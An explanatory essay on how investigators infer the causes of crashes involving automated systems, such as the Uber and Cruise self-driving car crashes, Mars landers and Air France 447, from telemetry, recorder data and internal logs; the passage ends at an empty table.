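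The result is more sensitive to the log's reliability. The likelihoods of 0.01 and 0.02 hold only if the robot almost never writes this entry wrongly. If it wrote the entry a fifth of the time under either of the other explanations, perhaps by confusing the bicycle with a parked one nearby, the probability of a prediction fault would be only 0.68.

### Can better analysis recover what is missing?

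A more powerful method of analysis may not resolve an inconclusive trace, because no calculation on a set of data can increase the information those data contain about whatever produced them. This theorem of information theory is called the data-processing inequality. It applies here because the robot's decision affects its motion, the motion affects the telemetry, and the analysis has only the telemetry to work with. A simulation or a neural network may reveal a pattern that a person would have overlooked, but it cannot distinguish a missed bicycle from a badly predicted one if both faults produce the same readings equally often.

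The inequality applies only to analysis of the existing data, so gathering more telemetry can still help, depending on what the new data include. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about behavioural tests. Rival hypotheses about a model's alignment can predict identical behaviour in every situation the tests cover but different behaviour elsewhere. Even unlimited data from those tests cannot then separate the hypotheses. Likewise, investigators would learn nothing about how the delivery robot predicts the movement of bicycles from a thousand earlier trips along empty pavements.

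The inequality covers only the information in the trace, but an investigator who knows how the software works has more. Suppose the engineers read the robot's code and find that the ten-detection rule applies only above 1.5 metres per second. Below that speed, the robot brakes at the first detection. The telemetry shows that it was travelling at 1.2 metres per second. If no other rule could have suppressed the braking, the likelihood of the third explanation drops to zero. The other two products, 0.45 and 0.27, add up to 0.72, so the remaining explanations have probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. The uncertainty falls to 0.95 bits with no new readings. If the sensor inputs also survive, engineers can sometimes recompute the internal state.

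*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) finds that observers cannot infer a person's preferences from behaviour without assumptions about how that person plans, and that watching the same person in many more tasks may not help. Investigators face the same problem when a shuttle passes too close to cyclists, since its planner may give too little weight to clearance or may work from bad forecasts. Unlike researchers studying human preferences, however, investigators can ask the developer for the planning code.

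### How recorded information gets lost

So far we have assumed that the telemetry records the motion perfectly. Real recorders lose some of that information, so even more explanations can fit the same trace.

*Low sampling rates* leave gaps between readings. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, crashed shortly after take-off from New York, killing 265 people. Its tail fin and rudder had come off in flight. Investigators needed to know how the rudder had moved in the last few seconds, but the flight data recorder stored its position only twice a second. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), the rudder could move at 39 degrees per second, or 19.5 degrees between readings, and at that airspeed its travel was limited to 9.3 degrees either side of neutral. It could therefore have gone from neutral to full deflection between two readings. By the same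 figures, it could even have swung back again, a movement of 18.6 degrees in all, leaving two neutral readings with no sign of the movement. A European standard that the board cites recommends 16 readings a second, which would cut the possible movement between readings to about 2.4 degrees.

Equipment can also record new data less often than its nominal rate suggests. In 2007 the NTSB found that newer units, which assemble data for both cockpit displays and the recorder, did not update the recorder's data as often as the rules required, according to AIN's *NTSB concerned about FDR samplings* (2007). Such a recorder can store the right number of readings even though some of them repeat an old value.

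*Summaries* replace the original readings with simpler values. On flight 587, a computer smoothed the rudder signal before passing it to the recorder, and studies by the board and by Airbus confirmed that the stored values did not reflect the rudder's actual positions in the critical seconds. This surprised the investigators. In 1994 the board had asked the FAA to check other aircraft for filtered data, and the FAA had reported that its survey found none. The FAA later called that survey flawed, partly because it had not properly defined "data filtering".

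The investigators reconstructed the rudder's movements by checking the smoothed signal against other recorded data and an engineering simulator. They needed these additional sources because, by the data-processing inequality, processing the smoothed signal alone could not restore information lost in the smoothing. After three years, the board attributed the crash to the pilot's aggressive rudder inputs and also pointed to the sensitivity of the aircraft's rudder controls. The FAA acknowledged in a later rule, quoted by FlightGlobal, that the board had "expended significant time and resources" on recreating the movements.

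Reports on driverless cars can leave out far more. *My Precious Crash Data* notes that US companies report safety-critical events in text documents, and that testing policies often require only general information, such as the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was injured. An investigator with only that information could not test any of the three explanations for the delivery robot's behavior.

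*Trigger thresholds* can leave a crash with no record. Böhm, Kubjatko and colleagues (2020), in *New developments on EDR (Event Data Recorder) for automated vehicles*, point out that many collisions with pedestrians and cyclists do not reach the threshold. A car is so much heavier than a cyclist that the impact hardly changes the car's speed. The shuttle's recorder could therefore have missed the accident under investigation.

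Böhm and colleagues also describe a real collision between a car and a motorcycle at a junction. Neither vehicle had an event data recorder that an outside expert could read, and the glancing impact might not have triggered one. Investigators estimated the motorcyclist's speed from how far the rider was thrown. Such estimates can be off by 10 km/h in either direction, a wide margin in a 30 km/h zone. But the car had sent video to its manufacturer, and a prosecutor secured it by order. The video confirmed that the motorcyclist was speeding and showed that another car had blocked the driver's view, which the investigators could not have inferred from the motion of the two vehicles.

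*Overwriting* can destroy a record after the trigger has saved it. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that an event data recorder without enough free space replaces the previous event with the current one. According to NHTSA, US rules require recorders to lock the data only when an airbag has deployed. Hitting a cyclist often doesn't deploy the airbags, so a later knock against a kerb could erase the record of a fatal collision.

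A recorder also overwrites its temporary memory continuously while the vehicle drives, which limits how far back the saved data go. In the Virginia Tech study that led NHTSA to lengthen the standard five-second recording, recorders missed the moment when the driver began to steer away in 64% of intersection crashes, 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. Like the recording of De Santis and Di Benedetto's machine that starts one step late, such data may show the end of a manoeuvre without the part that would explain it. In *Data Collection for Incident Response for Vehicles with Autonomous Systems*, Rayno, Span and colleagues (2023) also identified recording duration as a potential problem. They examined network data and autonomy logs from an autonomous truck of the kind that shields road crews from traffic, and had a precise satellite positioning system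 to check them against.

*Clock misalignment* makes the order of events uncertain. Under the US crash recorder standard, a reading labelled "one second before impact" can come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the impact and the impact itself. At its speed, the shuttle travels 11 metres in that time. NHTSA adds that the different signals are not synchronised with one another. If the brake signal appears half a second before the speed begins to fall, the brakes may have been slow to respond, or the two readings may have come from different moments. The problem grows when investigators add street camera footage and witness accounts. *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* describes aligning such mixed evidence in time, and combining it when parts are missing or contradictory, as the central challenge of reconstructing the moments before a crash.

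*Lost or late transmission* affects systems that send their data elsewhere. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an air heating unit that reports to a central energy management system. A sensor in the unit detects dust, the fan begins to vibrate (which no sensor detects), the fan fails, and a second sensor then reports overheating. Suppose the operators must identify the failure within three steps of it. If reports can take three steps to arrive, the operators may have only the dust report by then, which also fits a unit whose fan still works. If reports from the same unit and sensors take at most two steps, the overheating report arrives in time to prove that the fan has failed. If the overheating report never arrives, the operators can never tell from the reports alone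 whether the fan failed.

Böhm and colleagues propose sending crash data automatically to an independent trustee so that it would survive if fire destroyed the recorder, but they acknowledge that this works only where the vehicle has network coverage. Transfers inside a vehicle can fail too. Some Ford cars from 2007 could store more than 20 seconds of data in the module that controls the engine and transmission. That module was a diagnostic tool with no reserve power, so the data could have been lost in a crash. Ford later moved the function to a recorder that meets the federal survival requirements, but which kept only the last five seconds.

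## What did internal records show in the Uber and Cruise crashes?

Two crashes of self-driving cars left both outward traces and internal records, so what each kind of evidence adds can be compared. In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Each car slowed or stopped at a moment that suggested it had detected the person, but the internal records showed a different reason in each case.

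### Tempe from the outside

The Uber car was a Volvo SUV driving itself along Mill Avenue at night, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and she died at the scene.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's system recorded the Volvo travelling at just under 45 mph until 2.5 seconds before impact. The car then slowed to 43.8 mph at 1.5 seconds, 40.5 mph at 0.2 seconds and 39.0 mph just before it hit the pedestrian. These speeds were consistent with data from the car's factory-fitted modules, which stored 8 to 15 seconds around the impact.

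In the dashboard video, the woman becomes visible about two seconds before impact, shoes first. The speeds and the video wrongly suggest that the car detected her as she came out of the dark, began slowing almost at once and ran out of room, although this account fits every reading.

Even without software records, investigators could correct part of the impression the video gave. They visited the site at the same time of night and found that people could see much better there than the video suggests. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving slowly towards the site saw a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The darkness in the video was therefore largely an effect of the camera. These checks show only what a person could have seen, not what the car detected or why it slowed down.

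### Tempe with the internal records

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what the software recorded about the woman. The table combines that report's timeline with the more precise speeds in the NTSB's final report.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for her | Predicted path | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still | |
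| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane | At 3.6: slow down for a right turn |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way | Steer around her |
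| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency: hold back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Slow down gradually and sound an alert |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its type. A vehicle's goal was to follow its lane, while an object labelled "other" had no goal and was treated as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. The woman walked steadily across the road, but after most label changes the software treated her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in. Neither prediction put her in the car's path.

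The system was also not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her measured speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

These entries show a fault that investigators could not have found from external evidence alone. The radar had detected the pedestrian more than three seconds before she appears in the video, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, so brighter headlights or a longer-range sensor would have been the wrong remedy. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and reported that a newer version braked in time in a simulation of the crash.

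The records also show why the car slowed. Its route turned right at Curry Road, about 400 feet beyond the crash site, and 3.6 seconds before impact the software made a plan to slow down for the turn. At that moment it did not predict that the woman would enter the car's path, so the NTSB found that the system did not reduce speed in response to her. Investigators could establish this from the plan's recorded time and purpose, but not from a route map and the car's speeds alone, because a gentle response to a pedestrian could have produced much the same speeds.

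### The suppressed second

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer steer around the pedestrian as planned. Uber defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres.

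A counterfactual test suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little. The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the delay began. Stopping at the permitted braking limit of 7 m/s² would have taken almost 27 metres (19.3² divided by 2 × 7). Under a second Uber rule, if the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to soften it, but only sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Without the delay, it would have done this a second earlier. For the car to brake hard, Uber would have had to change the second rule as well, and after the crash it changed both.

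About 0.2 seconds before impact, the software planned a gradual slowdown. At 0.02 seconds before impact, the operator took the steering wheel, which switched the system off. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the planned slowdown had begun by then. The car lost 1.5 mph between those two moments, slowing about three times as fast as in the previous second. That would fit a slowdown that had started, but a mismatch of a few tenths of a second between the speed readings and the event times could produce the same figures.

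### Where the Tempe evidence came from

The internal data came from Uber, which gave investigators a summary of the relevant events and, at their request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, from which they built the timeline. The division's chief of staff was also a member of the NTSB group that studied the automation. The Volvo's modules provided a separate check on the car's motion but recorded no labels or predictions, so the most informative columns of the table rest on Uber's records. These entries reflect badly on Uber's design, which is some reason to believe them, though a weaker one than an independent check would be.

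The Volvo's own data also needed interpretation. One module recorded a possible departure from the road, which caused the driver's seat belt to tighten 1.7 seconds after impact. The car had not left the road. Investigators concluded from the timing that it had made contact with the woman's body a second time, and that the module had misclassified the jolts.

The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. This main finding did not depend on the software's decisions. A camera facing into the car showed her looking down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. But the tablet's log showed she had not touched it in the last 19 minutes, and records from the streaming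 companies showed her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

Uber's internal data helped show that the driver's distraction mattered. Investigators used the recorded positions of the car and the pedestrian to work out that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

### San Francisco from the outside

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a human-driven Nissan. When the light changed, both cars drove across the junction. A pedestrian crossing the far side against the signal passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, threw her into the robotaxi's path and later left the scene. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped for about a twentieth of a second. It then drove another 20 feet (6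 metres) with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph, before stopping again.

Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with officials and the press, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged their timelines and drew safety lessons that were outside the scope of both reports.

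Visible evidence was enough to establish the dragging. A contractor who photographed the scene that night saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi had finally stopped. The next morning, a Cruise engineer noted that people outside engineering could also infer the dragging by comparing video from before the impact with a bystander's footage of the final position.

Speed data and video also show that the robotaxi began braking a quarter of a second before it hit the pedestrian and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph at impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the car "braked aggressively", but the hard braking came after contact.

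It is less clear whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane 21.5 feet ahead, and concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable. Koopman emphasises that stopping in time was physically possible. Both can be right, because a car that waited until she landed would have had to command the brakes at that instant, leaving no time for the software to interpret what had happened. Braking slightly later might still have reduced her injuries, but Exponent did not estimate by how much.

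In the last few seconds, the robotaxi stopped, moved off slowly and stopped again with a person trapped beneath it. An observer could also reasonably, but mistakenly, conclude that it had started to pull over, detected her and halted.

### San Francisco with the internal records

The robotaxi tracked the woman for more than 38 seconds before it hit her, and labelled her correctly until the Nissan struck her. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed its lane because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. Koopman argues that this acceleration may have broken a California rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. When she stopped in front of the Nissan, her predicted path and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either path conflicted with the robotaxi's own, not what might follow if the Nissan hit her.

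After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software tracked and labelled her only intermittently. It braked because it detected something in the space ahead, without recognising what it was.

According to Exponent's analysis in the Cruise filing, the decisive error came at impact, when the collision-detection software classified a frontal impact as a side impact. The software used the latest tracking data to determine which side of the car had been hit. The woman was lying low in front of the car, where the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, and the tracking data placed her in the wrong position. The software's rules required an emergency stop after a frontal impact of this kind, but after a side impact they required the car to pull over into the outermost lane.

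A second error, in the robotaxi's map, contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, so the software should have accepted its first stopping place. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software kept searching for somewhere to stop. Speed data and street video would not have revealed this configuration error.

Exponent found that the software's failure to label the woman consistently as a person did not affect the car's movement after the collision, because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. The dragging resulted from the software's mistake about her position. Establishing this required both the log and the documents describing the collision rules.

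A wheel fault caused the final stop; the software still had not recognised the pedestrian. As the car dragged her, her body interfered with its left rear wheel, which turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated the growing discrepancy as a fault and, 5.8 seconds after impact, entered a degraded state that made the car stop. It came to rest three seconds later. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Koopman notes that without the wheel fault, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

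The reason the Cruise car stopped affects how engineers can prevent similar accidents. No function for detecting a trapped person had worked. If one had stopped the car, engineers might have tried to make that detection faster. Instead, the recall covered 950 driving systems and changed the collision-detection software. Cruise said that a car with the update would have stayed where it was.

Koopman proposes a broader rule that a car should wait after a collision while remote staff briefly assess the situation before it moves. Outward evidence alone would justify this rule, since it showed a car driving off with an injured person underneath. Because the rule does not depend on the details of the fault, it would also cover failures that nobody has yet diagnosed, but it would block traffic for longer.

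The internal evidence also has weaknesses. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were accurate or complete, and the public version of its report omits much of the object-tracking analysis. Koopman recommends assuming that both the Exponent and Quinn Emanuel reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Smith (2024) adds in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, yet its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

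### The clip that ended too soon

Cruise had evidence of the dragging from the start, but the evidence was slow to reach the people handling the company's response. Within seconds of the collision, the robotaxi sent a three-second video to the remote assistance centre in Arizona. About three minutes after the crash, it sent a 14-second clip that showed another driver's Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her into the robotaxi's path. The clip was genuine, but it misled people because it ended before the robotaxi's most serious error, which was pulling over and dragging her.

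Early news reports had blamed the robotaxi alone, and Cruise's managers concentrated on correcting them. Staff made a slowed-down, 21-second version of the clip to show journalists. Just after midnight, they also drafted a statement saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that the staff who drafted it did not yet know this was false.

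Better evidence was already available or soon would be. Remote staff had connected to the car within five seconds of impact, while it was still moving. According to notes that a Cruise employee took more than a week later, one of the staff had seen and heard the bumps, although Quinn Emanuel could not confirm this. The full 45-second video, from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody was notified until the rest of the car's data had uploaded at 6:28. The contractor's photographs were in the company's database by 2:23.

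At 3:45 a.m., 6.3 hours after the crash, a director of systems integrity became the first to state plainly in an internal channel that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath. The director had worked this out from the remote assistance data.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials later that morning. Staff planned to play the full video in those meetings and wait for questions instead of describing the dragging themselves, but poor internet connections interrupted the video in three of them. The video played properly and led to a discussion of the dragging only in an afternoon meeting with the city's transport, police and fire departments. Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA that day, but staff kept giving journalists the false statement into the afternoon, and the company's written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash omitted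 the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and judgement. It did not interview the regulators and could not determine which video California's Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its workforce.

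### How much evidence each finding needed

Investigators often had more evidence than a particular finding required. The table gives the least that would have supported each one.

| Crash | Finding | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The car lost almost 6 mph before impact | Speed readings from the Volvo's modules |
| Tempe | The operator was looking down | Video from the camera facing into the car |
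| Tempe | Her account was streaming a programme | The streaming companies' records |
| Tempe | The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact | Time-stamped object list |
| Tempe | Changing labels spoiled the predictions | Object list with predicted paths, and an explanation of the prediction rules |
| Tempe | The car was slowing for a right turn | Log of plans, with times and reasons |
| Tempe | The software held back braking for one second | Log of emergency states |
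| Tempe | Whether the final slowdown began | Unresolved: it needed brake commands and brake response on one clock |
| San Francisco | The car dragged the woman about 20 feet | Scene photographs, or video that runs to the final stop |
| San Francisco | Braking began too late to avoid her | Speed readings and video |
| San Francisco | The car moved off because it identified a side impact | Log of the collision type and the chosen response |
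| San Francisco | A map error contributed | The map version in use, and the rules for stopping places |
| San Francisco | A wheel discrepancy caused the final stop | Wheel speeds and a log of fault states |
| San Francisco | Staff knew of the dragging by 3:45 a.m. | Internal messages |

The entries that disproved the outside interpretation of each crash contain little data: a plan with a time and a reason, a collision type, and a fault state. A recorder could store all three without keeping any raw sensor data. Exponent needed more data to explain why the collision type was wrong, because the explanation depended on what the lidar could detect of a person lying close to the bumper.

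### What the internal records did not explain

The Tempe logs recorded the effects of Uber's design choices but not the reasons for them. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The crash records could not have shown what Volvo's system would have done, because it was switched off and made no decisions.

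Investigators also could not learn from the logs why Uber was testing software that did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing this way, and its training courses prepared them for it. The NTSB used interviews and company documents to trace the problem to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras could have revealed phone use, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

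For Cruise, the comparable question is why its engineers allowed a car to drive off a twentieth of a second after stopping on top of something it had not identified. The log shows that the software followed its rules, and Exponent found no sign of hardware or software failure, so the explanation must be how people chose those rules. Koopman suggests that public anger about stranded robotaxis blocking San Francisco's streets may have encouraged designs that cleared the road quickly. Neither commissioned report tested that idea, because Exponent's remit did not cover safety culture and Quinn Emanuel's did not cover the safety of Cruise's operations.

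## How far can investigators get without the internal state?

In Tempe, investigators could read how the software had labelled the pedestrian from one moment to the next. Many accidents leave no such record, so investigators have to work from wreckage, any surviving telemetry and tests on similar equipment. More data does not always resolve the important questions. Investigators could not settle one such question with an airliner's recorder that stored about 1,300 parameters, but they needed only a single pedal reading to answer the main question about a car crash in Texas.

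### No descent data: Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was due to land on 3 December 1999. Its design did not allow it to transmit from shortly before it separated from its cruise stage, about ten minutes before landing, until it was on the ground. NASA never received another signal. Investigators had the design documents, the test results and telemetry from the journey to Mars, but no readings from the descent.

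The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission for NASA, appointed a review board. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) goes through about 50 possible failures, from a flawed heat shield to a jammed antenna. The board assessed whether each was plausible given the design precautions, the tests before launch and the equipment still working when telemetry stopped. According to SpaceNews' *TESTIMONY BEFORE THE HOUSE SCIENCE COMMITTEE*, seven remained plausible, including loss of control, a landing site that no lander of this design could survive, and a collision with the lander's own parachute or backshell.

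One of the seven had much stronger support than the others. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that detected touchdown and signalled the software to shut down the engines. Tests showed that the sensors could produce a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, and nobody had required the software to clear such signals before using the sensors. The software was to start using them 40 metres above the ground, where a stored false signal would have made it shut down the engines immediately. The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second at that height. Gravity on Mars is 3.7 m/s², so it would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second, roughly nine times the planned landing speed.

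A test before launch could have revealed the fault, but engineers wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly for the test and did not repeat it with the correct wiring.

A second panel, in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), called early engine shutdown the most probable cause. It also set out what that judgement depended on. Nobody could know whether the lander had got as far as firing its descent engines, but if it had, early shutdown was "almost certain". In terms of probability:

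P(early shutdown) = P(reached powered descent) × P(early shutdown, given that it did)

The ground tests put the last factor close to 1, but they could not show whether the heat shield, the parachute and everything else had worked up to that point. If an investigator thought there was an 80% chance that they had, the probability of early shutdown would be a little under 80%, and more leg tests could not raise it above 80%.

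Two small Deep Space 2 probes travelled to Mars with the lander and were due to hit the surface separately on the same day. They also sent nothing. The panel could not identify a most probable cause for their loss. It found that the probes had not been adequately tested and were not ready for launch, so reviewers had few test results to help them rule out failures.

The panel called the lack of descent telemetry on the lander "a major mistake". Without that telemetry, engineers could not find out how the rest of the landing system had performed, including the parts that may have worked well.

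### Telemetry and simulation: Schiaparelli and Ingenuity

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli test lander crashed on Mars in October 2016 after its software also registered a landing before it had reached the ground. This time, the lander was transmitting data as it came down.

After its parachute opened, Schiaparelli rotated faster than its rotation sensor could measure. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the sensor's output stayed at its limit for a short time, and the software used that output to calculate the lander's orientation, producing a large error. The software then combined this orientation with radar measurements and calculated that the lander was below ground level.

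A wrong orientation can produce a negative altitude. A radar measures distance along its beam, and the height is that distance multiplied by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical. The cosine is negative for any angle above 90 degrees. If the software wrongly calculated an angle of 120 degrees, for example, it would convert a distance of 1,000 metres into a height of minus 500 metres.

The negative altitude also satisfied the condition for shutting down the thrusters. According to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*, the software determined whether the lander had touched down by comparing energies calculated from its altitude and vertical speed. An altitude below ground gave a negative potential energy, which was under the threshold from the start. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. Schiaparelli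 then fell from 3.7 km for 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

To test this explanation, engineers ran a computer simulation of the control system's response to the erroneous information. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* reports that the simulation clearly reproduced the lander's behaviour, though the agency called its conclusion "very preliminary" because an independent board had yet to report. The lander had released its parachute early, fired its thrusters briefly and switched on the equipment meant for use on the ground. The match was persuasive because few other faults would have produced all three.

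The board finished its work in 2017. Spaceflight Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks on ExoMars* reports that the board found no hardware fault in the parachute and concluded that the high rotation rates were real, which ruled out a simple sensor malfunction. The thrusters had worked as designed during their short firing. A NASA orbiter had photographed the parachute and backshell lying apart from the main impact site, as expected if they had come off in the air.

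The board explained the software's response better than it explained the rotation. The opening of a parachute is hard to model, and the mission's own analysis had not reproduced it realistically. The lander's spin had also changed unexpectedly during entry, probably because its thermal blankets wore away unevenly, but this had no apparent link to the crash. Engineers needed a full explanation less because they could address the problem in software. BBC's *Schiaparelli* reports the board's view that the lander could still have survived the sensor error if other checks had been in place. One obvious check would be to reject any altitude below ground level.

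David Parker, then ESA's director of human spaceflight and robotic exploration, said that the team's in-depth analysis had depended on the data relayed during Schiaparelli's descent. Without those data, the investigators would have had a possible software fault but no proof that the lander had survived long enough for the fault to matter, much like the investigators of Mars Polar Lander.

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made its 72nd and last flight on Mars on 18 January 2024. It estimated its motion by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. Telemetry showed it climbing to 12 metres, hovering, and starting to descend after 19 seconds. By 32 seconds it was back on the ground and had stopped communicating. Contact resumed the next day, and photographs later showed broken rotor blades.

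In December 2024, JPL announced that its engineers' most likely explanation was that smooth sand ripples had given the helicopter's camera too few features to track. On this account, the helicopter misjudged its horizontal speed, landed on a slope while moving sideways, and tilted so abruptly that the blades snapped. JPL acknowledged that other scenarios also fitted the data. The photographs show the bland terrain and the damage, but engineers had to infer the navigation error that connects them.

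### Air France 447 before and after the recorders

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilot who was flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

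Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres. Until then, the French investigation authority, the BEA, had floating debris and the automatic maintenance messages the aircraft had sent by satellite. Cabin parts from the whole length of the aircraft were crushed vertically, which pointed to a high vertical speed at impact. Some containers for the passengers' oxygen masks were still closed, so the cabin had not lost pressure. Scrape marks on a piece of the wing showed that the flaps were retracted.

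Investigators later had an unusual chance to check their reconstruction against the flight recorders. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) states that the flight data confirmed the findings from the debris and wreckage. It also corrects an inference about the crew. Investigators had wrongly assumed that a maintenance message depended on a particular display mode, and so concluded that the crew had selected that mode, but the recorder showed that the crew never had. The reconstruction was correct about the aircraft's physical condition but wrong about a human action inferred from a computer's message.

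Before the recorders were recovered, the investigators did not know the sequence of events that led to the crash. The data recorder contained about 1,300 parameters, and the BEA (2012) recalled in a seminar paper that the investigators then needed only hours to understand what had happened. Understanding why took much longer, and the final report came out 14 months after the recovery.

Investigators answered part of that question by simulation. They put the copilot's recorded inputs into a model of the aircraft and compared the resulting motion with the flight data. They found that the aircraft had pitched up and down mainly because of his inputs. Without those inputs, it would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. This comparison tested whether turbulence could have caused the climb. The investigators had adjusted the simulated gusts to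 fit the recorded data, which made a match easier to get, but the gusts had only a small effect on pitch.

The model was valid only for conditions that test pilots had explored, so this simulation had to stop 54 seconds after it began, just after the stall warning started to sound continuously. A separate simulation of the flight control computers ran to the end of the flight. The control surface positions it calculated were consistent with the recorded ones, so the computers had responded to the pilots as designed.

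### What had the flight director shown?

An A330's flight director calculates how the aircraft should be flown and displays the result as a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main screen. When the horizontal bar moves up, the pilot should raise the nose. The recorder stored whether the bars were visible and which mode the system was in, but not where the bars were. It also didn't store the airspeed shown on the right-hand screen, which the copilot was using, because the rules required only the data from the left-hand pilot's display.

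The BEA therefore had to recalculate the position of the bars, which required the missing airspeed. Investigators combined the flight data, the satellite messages and fault messages from two guidance computers found on the seabed. The computers' messages had no accurate times, so they matched them to events on the flight recorders. They established that the copilot's airspeed probe began to freeze at about 2:10:04 and was clear by 2:10:46 at the latest. It had also cleared at least once in between, but they couldn't tell for how long.

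Investigators worked out two histories for the probe, one with the longest possible icing and one with the shortest. They then calculated the highest and lowest possible positions of the horizontal bar. The two were close together for some periods, but for a total of 14 seconds investigators could establish only the highest position.

The reconstruction was accurate enough to reveal a serious problem with the flight director. Its bars had disappeared and returned several times, and its mode had changed from holding altitude to holding a rate of climb. At 2:10:47 the bars reappeared with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute, and the horizontal bar indicated slightly more nose-up. Four seconds later the stall warning sounded. A pilot has to lower the nose to escape a stall, so the display was indicating the opposite of what the copilot needed to do.

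Whether he followed it is much less certain, as the BEA's wording shows.

| Claim | Basis | How sure the BEA was |
|---|---|---|
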